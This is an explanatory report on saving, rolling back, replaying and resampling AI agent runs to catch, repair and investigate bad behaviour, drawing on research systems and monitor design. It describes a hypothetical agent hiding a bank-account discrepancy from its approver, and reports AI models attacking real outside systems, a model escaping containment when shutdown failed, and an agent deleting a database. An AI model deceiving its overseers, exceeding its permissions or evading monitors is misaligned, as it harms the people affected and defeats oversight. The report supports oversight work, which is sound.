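# Snapshots, Replay and Resampling of AI Agent Runs as Oversight Tools

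## What does it mean to snapshot, replay or resample an agent's run?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and reading the results. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out and records these actions. With that record and copies of the files and programs the agent was using, people can return a run to an earlier point, play it back, or let the model continue from the same point a hundred times and compare what happens. AI companies and researchers have begun to use these operations for oversight, which includes catching, repairing, investigating and forecasting bad behaviour by agents.

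The techniques are older than language models. Researchers in fault-tolerant computing developed distributed snapshots, which capture a consistent state across several machines, and rollback-recovery protocols, which restart a computation from such a state after a failure. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) treats both as the foundation for saving and restoring an agent's work. Programmers know replay from time-travel debuggers, which record every step of a program's execution so that someone can go back through it (PHP Dictionary, *Temporal Replay*).

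### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the core of OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the text requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer without requesting a tool. A single task can take hundreds of rounds.

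In Codex, every request to the model contains the whole conversation so far, and each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. An overseer can therefore cut the record at any point and have the text the model was reading when it chose its next action. But when the conversation grows too large for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and from then on an overseer would have to keep the shortened version.

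A run's trajectory is the ordered record of its instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A booking agent may end its trajectory by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices. It reads an invoice, checks it against the supplier's record, asks a manager for approval, pays, and files the receipt. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar workflow to study what goes wrong when agents recover from failures. In one run, the invoice gives a different bank account from the one on the supplier's record and warns of a late fee from the next day. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before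 it acts, the agent notes the difference and attributes it to a change of bank. It then asks the manager to approve the payment without mentioning the account. The manager approves, and the agent sends the money.

### Five operations

A *snapshot* is a saved state from which someone can later restore a run. Agent frameworks often call it a checkpoint. The harness copies the state without generating anything new, and the run continues as before. In the example, the harness might take one snapshot after the agent has checked the invoice and another after the manager has replied. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for managing agents' state, takes snapshots between tool calls, when no action is half finished.

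*Rollback* returns the run and its environment to an earlier snapshot. Everything in the snapshot stays fixed, the later steps drop out of the live run, and nothing new appears until the agent resumes. After a rollback to the first snapshot, the invoice agent can again see the two account numbers, and its run no longer includes the message to the manager, although the manager still has it. Someone must also decide how much the agent should know about the abandoned attempt. Guo and colleagues point out that keeping the old history can mislead an agent about changes that no longer exist, but discarding it loses the evidence of what failed. Their system restores the environment and then adds to the agent's context a description of the restored state and of how earlier attempts from it ended.

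*Replay* reruns a recorded run using the recorded outputs instead of getting new ones from the model. The software company Temporal uses replay to help long-running programs recover from crashes. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* gives the example of a pizza-ordering program that crashes partway through an order. A second process runs the program again from the start, but takes the results of completed steps from the log instead of repeating them. This works only if the program requests the same steps in the same order. In another of Temporal's examples, a program draws the random number 84, so it waits four hours. On replay it draws 14 and skips the wait, and the replay fails because its steps no longer match the log.

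Replay can also run the tools again where that does no harm. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) rebuilds an earlier state of a simulated retailer's back office by executing the agent's recorded actions again and checking that every result matches the original byte for byte. Whether or not the tools run again, the model's outputs stay as recorded. A replay of the invoice run would therefore show where the agent left out the account number, but not whether it would leave it out again.

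An overseer can answer that question by *resampling*, which means restoring a point in the run and having a model generate a new continuation from there, usually many times. Everything before that point, called the prefix, stays fixed, while the reasoning, actions and results after it are new. For the invoice run, an overseer might restore the moment before the message to the manager, generate a hundred continuations, and count how many mention the account. The agent's tool calls in those continuations should not reach the real bank, so the overseer can run the tools in an isolated copy of the environment or have another model write plausible results. Anthropic used the second method in its 2026 alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

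*Edited resampling* changes one thing in the record before the new draws, to test whether that thing influenced the action. The overseer could delete the late-fee warning from the invoice and draw another hundred continuations. If the agent now mentions the account far more often, the warning contributed to the omission. The comparison needs the unedited draws as its baseline, since the agent might have behaved better on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis build this control into their scoring. They swap one action in a failed run for another, let the agent continue five times, and then do the same with the original action left in place:

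repair score = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations with the swap and in one of five without it, the swap raises the observed success rate by 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80%.

The wording of an edit also matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' chains of thought and found that handwritten ones changed decisions less than sentences the model had produced at that point. An edit may therefore have a weak effect because it was clumsily worded, even if the idea behind it was relevant.

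People in the field use these terms differently. LangChain, whose LangGraph framework many developers use to build agents, uses "replay" for an operation that calls the model again and may give different results, which this report calls resampling. Its "fork" changes the saved state before continuing, which this report calls edited resampling. Guo and colleagues use "fork" for any isolated branch from a saved state, edited or not.

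### Four layers of state

How much of a run these operations can cover depends on what the snapshot contains. An agent's state has four layers, and most tools save only some of them.

| Layer | In the invoice run | Can a snapshot restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The instruction, the invoice text, the agent's reasoning, the manager's reply | Yes, from a copy of the text |
| Framework bookkeeping | A note that approval is complete and payment comes next | Yes, if the framework saves its own progress |
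| Files and running processes | The downloaded invoice, the ledger, an open accounting program | Files usually; processes only if the tool copies the machine's memory too |
| Outside world | The manager's inbox, the bank's records | Normally no |

Wu and colleagues sorted twelve systems by how much state each one restores. Some restore only the framework's own records, which Wu and colleagues take to include the conversation. Others also restore the project's files, and the most thorough systems copy a whole operating environment, including its memory and running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong and Du, 2026), for example, pairs each copy of the files with a copy of process memory from the same moment. None of these systems restores the outside world. Guo and colleagues compared six existing framework and sandbox tools (a sandbox is an isolated environment for running an agent's commands) and found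 that none restored the state of remote services.

Even the layers of a run that a snapshot could restore are not always restored together. Anthropic's developer kit for its coding agent Claude Code can rewind files on disk, but it leaves the conversation as it was. Claude Code's rewind feature also cannot undo changes that the agent made to files through shell commands, because it tracks only edits made with the agent's own editing tools. Conversely, removing turns from the prompt does not reverse a file write or a request that has already left the machine, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

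The state after a rollback is therefore often a mixture. In the model that Wu and colleagues propose, it combines the saved version of whatever the snapshot covers, a newer or older version of whatever it omits, and the outside world as it stands at the time of the rollback. These parts may never have existed together before. In their invoice workflow, such a mixture led the agent to pay twice on one approval, because the restored record showed the payment as pending when the bank had already made it.

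### One run is one draw from many

At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token becomes part of the text that determines the next choice, so a different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different action and a different result. After a few rounds, two runs that began identically may look nothing alike. Tool results can vary as well. The recorded trajectory is therefore one sample from a distribution over continuations that could have followed the same prefix.

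Macar and colleagues conclude that a single chain of thought is an inadequate basis for explaining what a model does. Nobody can write out the full distribution of possible continuations, but repeated sampling can estimate the part that matters. For the invoice agent, that part is the probability *p* that, from the moment before it contacts the manager, it goes on to hide the discrepancy. The recorded run shows only that *p* is not zero. The agent might do this once in a thousand runs or nearly every time, and these call for very different responses. The share of many fresh samples in which the agent hides the discrepancy estimates *p*, and more samples make the estimate more precise.

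Good behaviour in a single run is equally weak evidence. If the agent hides the discrepancy in one run out of ten, a reviewer who reads only one run will probably see nothing wrong. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. In a more troubling case from Anthropic's assessment, an internal research model was attacking a real target, realised that its surroundings were not a simulation, and stopped. That transcript alone is fairly reassuring, but when the investigators resampled it, the model continued the attack in most of the other continuations. They concluded that the decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

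Such variation is routine. Wu and colleagues had a DeepSeek model carry out 347 benchmark tasks in each of five agent systems, then restored a randomly chosen snapshot from each run to test whether the later steps would be the same. In 67.7% of the 1,735 executions, the new path differed from the old one in a way that could affect the task's result. An overseer who restores an agent and lets it continue should therefore not expect to see the original run again, though the figure does not measure how often runs do harm.

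### What an overseer can do with these operations

Overseers use these operations to stop and repair a run, judge a suspicious step, investigate an incident, and forecast how a new model will behave.

Stopping and repairing a run requires a monitor, which is a person, program or model that checks the agent's actions for signs of harm, and a snapshot worth going back to. Rollback is most useful before an action has effects outside the machine. In one of Canale and Soulis's tests, a supervising model sees the run so far before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and may replace one such action with another. The newest snapshot is not always the right one to restore. Zhang and Liu describe an agent that saves an approved version of a document and later saves an edit that fails a required check, so restoring the latest save brings back the rejected work. Similarly, the invoice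 agent's snapshot from after the manager's reply contains an approval that the manager gave without knowing about the account, so a repair has to start from the earlier snapshot.

Judging a suspicious step requires knowing what the agent tends to do at that point. A monitor that reads the message to the manager can detect that the account number is missing, but not how often the agent would omit it. Resampling the step can help estimate this, and if the harness holds the payment in the meantime, the result is available before the money is sent. Resampling does not establish whether the agent meant to deceive. An agent may omit the account number in ninety samples out of a hundred simply because it treats changes of bank as unimportant.

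After an incident, investigators can use edited resampling to test an explanation of why the agent acted as it did. In its first report on its incidents, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. The company later withdrew that account as too strong, after its investigators had examined the reasoning more closely, looked at the models' internal activity, and resampled the transcripts with altered evidence about whether the systems were real. Making it clearer that the systems were real changed what one of the models wrote about possible harm much more than what it did.

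Forecasting runs a different model on an unchanged record. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to the company's other pre-release safety checks. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes the procedure. OpenAI takes the opening parts of recent real conversations, has the unreleased model write the next reply to each, searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and estimates how common each kind will be. After the release, it repeats the measurement on real traffic and compares the results. A company about to give its invoice agent a new model could do something similar with last month's runs by cutting each one just before the request for approval and having the new model write that request. Because the old model wrote everything before the cut,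 the test could miss problems caused by the new model's own earlier steps.

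## How is an agent's state saved, and how faithful is the copy?

All of these uses depend on what the harness saved while the agent was running. A copy of the conversation takes little space but omits everything the agent did to the machine. Copying the whole machine captures far more, though it can take seconds. Most tools save something in between. Wu and colleagues' *Safe to Resume?* classifies twelve systems. Five of them, including LangGraph and CrewAI, save the framework's own records. Hermes, Cline, Gemini CLI and Claude Code save the project's files, and E2B, Crab and DeltaBox save files together with running processes.

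### Conversation and framework records

*Turn* (2026) describes a programming language for agents. A program written in it can pause and save its logical state to a text file, which holds the program's current position and variables, the model's context and the agent's memory. For an agent with 5,000 memory entries, the file was 203 kilobytes and took less than 7 milliseconds to save and reload. This delay hardly matters, since a request to a model takes at least 100 milliseconds.

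An agent that gets back only its chat history often cannot finish its work. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents had already completed, crashed each run once at a random point, restored part of the state and replayed the remaining recorded actions. When they restored only the chat history, 13% of Claude Code's runs and 8% of runs by another agent, iFlow, still passed on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The later actions relied on files and programs that no longer existed.

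A live model can sometimes repair the damage. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, chat-only recovery succeeded on 28% of tasks with a live model, compared with 6% with recorded model outputs. This helps a user who wants the task finished, but an overseer would see the agent rebuild its workspace, which it never had to do in the original run.

LangGraph saves more structure. A developer describes the agent's work as a graph of steps, which LangGraph runs in rounds called super-steps. Steps in the same round run together, possibly in parallel. According to LangChain, LangGraph takes a snapshot at the end of each round, and a run can resume only from one of these boundaries. If the invoice agent's check, approval request and payment are three consecutive steps, LangGraph takes a snapshot after each. But an overseer cannot return to the moment before the message to the manager if the developer has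 put the agent's whole loop into a single step, because LangGraph then takes no snapshots between the agent's actions.

Inspect, an AI model testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can save a test run at regular intervals, such as every three turns, and resume it after a crash. This works only with agents that support the feature.

### Project files and databases

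Hermes, a general-purpose agent, keeps old versions of files in a hidden repository of Git, the version-control program, and leaves the user's own repository untouched. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that the feature is off by default. When it is on, Hermes takes a snapshot of the project before it edits a file or runs a command from a list of destructive ones, at most once per directory in each turn of the conversation. It keeps up to 20 snapshots per project and 500 megabytes in total. It skips files over 10 megabytes, directories with more than 50,000 files and Git repositories nested inside the project, and it takes no snapshots when its commands run in a container.

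These limits are reasonable for a user who wants to undo a bad edit, but they can leave gaps in an investigator's record. By default, Hermes deletes the snapshots of projects that nobody has touched for seven days, and if a snapshot fails, the agent's action still goes ahead. A rollback also keeps any files that the user has edited since, unless the user asks for a full restore, so the resulting folder may not match any earlier point in the run. A list of commands also can't cover every way of changing a file. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls in the Terminal-Bench runs that Wu, Chang and colleagues recorded, and a command that starts a script doesn't show which files the script will change.

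*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) avoids this guesswork by recording the conversation and the changes to the agent's workspace folder at every model decision. When the agent rewinds, the system reuses the logged model outputs and tool results from before the chosen point instead of querying the model or calling the tools again. Rewinding does not undo network requests or restore the state of running services.

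Snapshots in Replit, a service for building apps with an AI agent, also include the database. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists it alongside the project's files, installed packages, settings and conversation. By default, a rollback does not restore the database. The user must choose to include the development database, and restoring the production database, which holds the live app's data, requires a separate procedure. If the invoice agent kept its ledger in such a database, a default rollback could return the agent to a point in the conversation before it recorded the payment, while the ledger still showed the payment. Replit's agent takes snapshots at milestones, such as a finished feature, so the nearest one may be many actions before the step an overseer wants to examine.

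Restoring the chat and the files is enough for some tasks but not others. When Wu, Chang and colleagues did this, every run passed on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in software projects and are graded only on the final code. On Terminal-Bench, where many tasks need a program to keep running in the background, 28% of Claude Code's runs and 42% of iFlow's passed.

### Running processes and memory

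A copy of the files misses whatever programs hold in memory, such as a half-completed browser form or a server the agent started an hour ago. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), a Linux tool, can save this too by freezing a group of processes and writing their memory, open files and network sockets to disk. Developers often use it through Podman, a program that runs software in isolated containers. The container stops while CRIU writes the data, and a restored container continues from exactly the same point, according to Podman. The saved data takes up roughly as much space as the processes were using in memory. Cloud companies offer similar features. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox environments with Pod snapshots* describes how to pause an agent's sandbox, move it to another machine, or start several new ones from one saved state.

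*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses CRIU and Podman to train agents that operate apps by clicking and typing. Between two of the agent's actions, CRIU saves the running processes, including the browser's memory, and Podman packages them with the container's file changes. The original run can carry on. Later, the researchers load the package into another container and give the agent its earlier conversation. The restored browser still has the data its pages held in memory, which a screenshot or the browser's stored files would not fully capture.

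Restoring a snapshot closes its network connections so that each copy of the run can open its own. Podman has an option to preserve open connections, but not for a copy that runs under a new name, because that copy gets a different network address, according to Arch Linux's *podman-container-restore(1)*. An overseer who wants a hundred copies of the invoice agent's machine therefore has to let each one reconnect.

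Chai and colleagues next check that the container's services respond and that it can produce a screenshot. In further tests, they compare what the agent observes, and how the task's grading program scores the state, before and after the restore. These comparisons can miss differences. For example, two copies may show the same screen while a background download has finished in one and stalled in the other. The researchers state that their tests do not prove the two states are equivalent, or guarantee the same future behaviour when outside services or delayed events are involved.

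Restoring a snapshot took about 3 seconds in both environments. Repeating ten recorded actions from the start took 11 seconds in one and 16 in the other. Repeating the actions could also go wrong, because a page that loads more slowly the second time may not be ready for the next click.

Saving processes slows down when many agents share a machine. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that a snapshot of the files took at most 22 milliseconds on ZFS, a file system that copies data only when it changes. Saving 16 processes of 128 megabytes each at the same time with CRIU took 1.3 seconds, and saving 64 processes of one gigabyte each took 47 seconds.

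### Making frequent snapshots affordable

An overseer who wants to return to any step needs a snapshot after every action that changed something. Crab reduces the overhead by identifying those actions. It monitors the operating system for changes to files and processes, checks at the end of each turn which changes remain, and saves the files, the processes, both or neither accordingly. It takes the snapshot while the agent waits for the model's next reply, and holds the reply back if the snapshot is not yet complete.

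Crab skipped saving after 70% to 87% of turns, depending on the agent. The researchers labelled 2,063 turns by hand and found no lasting change that the monitor had missed. With one crash per task, every recovered run passed its benchmark, and tasks took at most 1.9% longer than without crashes or snapshots. Saving everything after every turn also gave perfect recovery, but with 96 containers on one machine it made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Perfect recovery here means that the restored machine was good enough for the recorded actions to succeed, which doesn't show that it was an identical copy.

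When the agent program runs inside the container, Crab deliberately doesn't track it, because its memory changes on every turn and each change would force a resource-intensive snapshot. After a restore, the agent program may be a turn or more behind the files. In an example from the paper, the agent program would add a letter to a file that already contained that letter. To prevent this, Crab answers the agent's repeated requests from a log, without carrying out the actions again, until the agent has caught up.

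DeltaBox stores only what has changed since the last snapshot. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues examined, an average step altered 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox puts the file changes made between snapshots in separate layers, so a rollback only has to switch layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen duplicate of the process from which it can quickly start a new copy, and a slower backup on disk. Dong and colleagues measured the following average times on coding tasks in which the agent repeatedly went back to try another approach:

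| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the original files once, then repeat the recorded actions | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| CRIU with copies of the files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox (copies a virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (copies a virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |

DeltaBox also saves the agent's state while the agent is waiting for the model, so saving does not delay the run. It is fast partly because it covers less of the machine. Several branches of a run share one virtual machine, and a rollback does not restore the core of its operating system or any files outside the task's own folder. A file that an agent had hidden elsewhere on the machine would still be there after a rollback.

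Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues, also saves only changed memory. It added 1% to 3% to the time agents needed for system administration, software configuration and database tasks. Complete Podman snapshots added 20% on the administration tasks and 59% on the configuration tasks. Planarian's and Crab's overheads are low enough that slowdown is no longer a good reason to run an agent without snapshots, at least for developers who control the machine it runs on.

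### Why an identical restore can give a different answer

The Crab, DeltaBox and Planarian papers used recorded model outputs in most of their measurements, because a live model would have taken a different path each time. Random sampling is the main cause. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable one. The same prompt should then, in principle, produce the same reply, but *CoRun* (2026) notes that replies can differ even when a user fixes the sampling settings and the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices.

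The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. To produce a token, a graphics processor (GPU) adds up many numbers, and the order can depend on how many other users' requests it is handling at that moment. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can decide between two candidate tokens that are almost tied, and from then on the model is continuing a different text. *CoRun* cites earlier work that found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst task scores when researchers repeated supposedly deterministic runs on hosted models.

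Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, removed this variation with GPU routines whose results do not depend on the other requests in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that this method, called batch-invariant computation, works but can slow generation considerably. In one test, ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens per second. When an eleventh request required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the total fell to about 415. *CoRun* measured a slowdown of up to 36.2 times for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. Its design reduces the slowdown by padding and scheduling requests so that the GPU does not need full batch invariance. *MarginGate* (2026) cites documentation for deterministic or batch-invariant modes in SGLang and vLLM, two programs that many companies use to run models.

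Deterministic inference lets a developer reproduce a particular continuation, which is useful for debugging. Overseers rarely need it, because replay takes the model's outputs from the log and resampling relies on variation between draws. A hundred draws with the same seed would all produce the same continuation, so an overseer couldn't use them to estimate how often the invoice agent hides the account number.

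### What changes between saving and restoring

Even a perfect copy of the machine runs at a later time, when the world outside it may have changed. The invoice agent acted when a late fee was one day away. If an overseer resamples the run a month later and the agent looks up the date, it will see that the deadline has passed and may no longer have a reason to hurry. The restored browser still holds its old login, but the bank's server may have ended that session, in which case the agent will see a login page instead of the account. The supplier's website may have changed as well. An overseer can set the clock back, but can supply the old web pages only if someone saved them during the original run.

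Taking snapshots can itself disturb a run. When Guo and colleagues tested agents on video games, they included a control version that took snapshots but could never return to them, because taking snapshots might affect the timing of the game's frames. This version scored higher than one that took no snapshots.

The record of the conversation may also be incomplete. Some companies return only a summary of their model's reasoning, or an encrypted version that the harness has to send back with the next request. If the harness saved only the readable text, nobody can rebuild the model's exact context. Shortening the conversation, as Codex does, causes a similar problem, because the full transcript then contains details that were no longer in the model's context.

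Finally, the company may have retired the model. A replay from the log still works, but only someone who has kept the model's weights (the numbers that define it) can resample from it to estimate how likely the original agent was to act as it did. Resampling with a newer model shows only what the newer model would do.

### What to record

Exact replay requires the harness to record everything that happened after the starting point, while resampling requires it to preserve the conditions under which the model chose its next action.

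| Record | Exact replay | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| The model's complete input at the chosen point, including instructions, tool descriptions, any hidden reasoning and any summary of earlier turns | Needed to check what the model read | Needed |
| Model outputs and tool results after that point, in order | Needed | Useful for comparison |
| Version of the harness, and of any code that controls the workflow | Needed | Needed if the agent will take further steps |
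| Times and random values that the code used | Needed | Needed only where they affect what the agent sees |
| Exact model version and sampling settings | Useful for reference | Needed, along with access to the model |
| Files, processes and databases | Needed if the tools will run again | Needed if the tools will run in a restored environment |
| Random seed and deterministic inference | Not needed | Not needed |

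The log should also record each action's branch. Otherwise, after a hundred continuations from one point, an investigator may be unable to tell the original run from the tests. *ACRFence* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for agents that resume from a snapshot, records the branch, tool name, arguments and surrounding system activity for every irreversible call. Guo and colleagues label each snapshot with its parent, its branch, the time and its position in the sequence of calls to outside services. They also mark whether every part of the snapshot was saved successfully, so that nobody restores an incomplete one.

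The further the new continuation has to run, the more of the agent's state an overseer needs to recreate. To find out how often the invoice agent leaves the account number out of its message to the manager, the overseer needs only the model's exact input and access to the same model, because they only have to read the message. To see whether the agent would go on to pay, they also need restored or simulated tools.

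## Does rollback catch and repair bad actions?

Restoring a snapshot can undo what a bad action did to an agent's files, but it doesn't show that the action was bad. Someone must notice the problem, halt the agent, choose a snapshot from before the damage, and make sure the agent continues differently. People call this whole sequence "rollback", although snapshot software only does the restoring. If a monitor misses the message in which the invoice agent leaves out the account number, the agent will still send the money, even if the harness has a snapshot from a minute earlier.

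### Noticing the problem

*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GA-Rollback, a system in which one model acts and a second, the assistant, checks each action and its result for errors. When the assistant finds an error, the system resets the environment, repeats the actions that came before the error, and shows the acting model the assistant's explanation. The system allows six rollbacks per task and discards the assistant's feedback when its confidence is low.

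The researchers tested GA-Rollback on arithmetic puzzles, simulated household chores and finding the right product in a simulated online shop. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as both agent and assistant, it solved 17.2% of the puzzles, compared with 5.4% for the same model without an assistant. In the shop, success rose from 34.0% to 41.2%, but this took five to six times as much computation. A simpler method called Reflexion, in which an agent writes down lessons from a failed attempt and starts again, did about as well, with 18.8% on the puzzles and 39.6% in the shop. Combining the two methods gave the best results, 23.6% and 45.2%.

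Much of the benefit depended on the assistant. Li and colleagues tested assistants of different sizes with the same acting model and rollback mechanism. The agent solved 6.8% of the puzzles with a 0.5-billion-parameter assistant and 19.4% with a 72-billion-parameter one.

A poor detector can also make things worse by interrupting attempts that were going well. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested GA-Rollback with three other models on household chores, simulated science experiments and general research questions. Compared with an agent that had no recovery method, GA-Rollback had a slightly higher average success rate with one model (41.0% against 39.2%) and a lower one with the other two (47.7% against 62.9%, and 70.0% against 71.9%). On the science tasks, GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task, while the paper's proposed method did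 so about once and succeeded more often.

Li and colleagues found that their assistant interfered with useful exploration in the household tasks. Making it wait until the agent had taken six actions raised success from 80.6% to 88.1%. That delay makes sense for an agent looking for an alarm clock, but the invoice agent could send a payment in fewer than six actions, before the assistant had examined any of them.

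In these experiments, an error is something that keeps the agent from finishing its task, but harmful actions often don't get in the way of the task. An agent that hides the account number gets its approval and moves on, so a detector that looks for stalled progress has nothing to detect. AgentRewind, the system by Zhuang and colleagues, has the same limitation because the agent itself decides when to rewind, and it will not ask to undo an action it sees nothing wrong with.

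### Delay, halting and how long snapshots last

Suppose the harness takes a snapshot every five minutes. At 10:01 the invoice agent overwrites part of the company's ledger, and at 10:41 a monitor detects the mistake. The eight snapshots from 10:05 to 10:40 may contain the damage, so the newest one that is certainly clean is from 10:00. Restoring it discards 41 minutes of work, including everything the agent did correctly.

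The number of suspect snapshots is roughly the detection delay divided by the interval between snapshots:

suspect snapshots ≈ 40 minutes ÷ 5 minutes = 8

Taking snapshots more often barely helps here. With a five-minute interval, the last clean snapshot is on average two and a half minutes older than the bad action. Halving the detection delay saves twenty minutes of work, while halving the interval saves about one minute and doubles the number of suspect snapshots.

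The harness must also still have the clean snapshot. In this example it needs to keep at least nine. If it keeps only the latest six, the oldest is from 10:15 and all six are suspect. With Hermes's limit of 20 per project, an agent that triggers twenty more snapshots before anyone notices the bad edit will push out the clean one. How long to keep snapshots depends on the longest time an overseer expects damage to go unnoticed, which may be weeks if only an audit would uncover it. Keeping every snapshot for that long takes a lot of storage, but a harness can delete some of them, for example by keeping one per hour after the first day.

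Noticing a problem limits the damage only if the agent then stops. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the safeguards for research jobs include a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

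The 35 seconds are counted from the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide to stop. The shutdown itself can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a September 2026 incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. At one snapshot every five minutes, that delay would have added thirty suspect snapshots.

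Even a working shutdown may be too slow to stop a single destructive command. At PocketOS, a software company, an agent deleted a database in nine seconds. Only a check before the command runs can prevent such damage. Once the command has run, the company depends on its snapshots to restore the data.

### Choosing a clean snapshot

The simplest rule is to restore the newest snapshot. Zhang and Liu built 24 test cases like their example of the rejected edit, in which the newest version of a document or table is not the approved one. Four cases used scripted content, and a language model wrote the documents in the other twenty. A system that restored the newest snapshot chose the unapproved version in all 24 cases, while one that checked the recorded approvals chose the approved version every time.

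Every run nevertheless ended with a file that passed the final check, because the later steps repaired whatever was wrong. A good final result is therefore not evidence that the system chose a good snapshot, and a reviewer who looked only at the finished document would not have known that the work had resumed from a rejected draft. The results do not show how often the newest snapshot is a bad choice in practice, because Zhang and Liu designed the cases to separate the two rules and told the system which versions were acceptable.

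Sometimes no snapshot is safe to continue from automatically. Zhang and Liu also tested a controller in 36 runs. In 24 of them, it had to refuse to continue, either because the evidence for the approval had expired or because an earlier action might already have had an outside effect. The controller made the right decision in all 36 runs, again under rules that the researchers had supplied.

An overseer often has less information than that. If nobody knows when the damage began but a test can detect it, the overseer can test the middle snapshot, then keep testing the middle of whichever half must contain the change. Four tests are enough to find the first damaged snapshot among fifteen, provided the damage stays visible once it has occurred.

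Going back too far has a price as well, as one of the tasks from Zhuang and colleagues shows. An agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. It repaired the library correctly but ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. The researchers compared three ways of dealing with such failures:

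- An agent that simply carried on made new malformed files, but their contents did not match the originals. It met nine of the ten requirements.
- An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the six files each time but lost the finished repairs. After 26 restarts it met eight requirements.
- An agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the cataloguing program. It kept the repairs, used the right setting and met all ten.

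### Should the agent remember the failed attempt?

An agent restored to an earlier point along with its conversation is in the same position as before and may well make the same mistake. The harness can reduce that risk by adding a note about what went wrong, as Planarian does, or by leaving the whole failed attempt in the conversation, including its outdated claims.

Zhuang and colleagues compared these options on 82 long engineering tasks. Each task has a hidden checklist, and whenever the agent submits its work, the test software describes the first requirement that the work does not meet. A run ends when the agent succeeds or fails the same requirement five times in a row. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

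| What happened after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The agent carried on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation restored, note added | 87.8% |
| Files restored, note added, failed attempt left in the conversation | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation restored, no note | 51.2% |
| Conversation restored, note added, files left as they were | 43.9% |

Wiping the agent's memory completely was worse than not rewinding at all. Restoring the conversation without the files was also worse than not rewinding, and it left the agent with false beliefs about its workspace.

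Yu and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. On the simulated science experiments, a DeepSeek model succeeded in 69.4% of tasks with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. Their notes record the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. They leave out statements about the agent's current situation, because a rollback makes them false. For the invoice agent, "the supplier's record lists a different account" would still be true after a rollback, but "the payment is ready to send" might not be.

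The evidence favours a short note for finishing tasks, but an overseer worried about harm has reasons to be more careful. If the agent writes the note itself, it may carry over the reasoning that caused the problem, such as the assumption that the supplier has changed banks. If a malicious instruction in a document misled the agent, a summary of the attempt could repeat that instruction. A note that explains why the monitor flagged the attempt also reveals to the agent what the monitor looks for. Neither Zhuang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested these risks.

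A reasonable compromise is to have someone other than the agent write the note and limit it to facts they have checked. In either case, the overseer should keep the full record of the failed attempt where the agent cannot read it.

### Finishing the task is not the same as repairing the harm

Most of these results are task success rates, but *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) scored the repair separately. Ten models first attempted simulated customer service and app-based tasks, and the study selected 129 points at which an agent had just made a mistake that changed data. Twelve models then took over from these points with the mistake still in place. They could not roll back, so they had to fix it with their ordinary tools.

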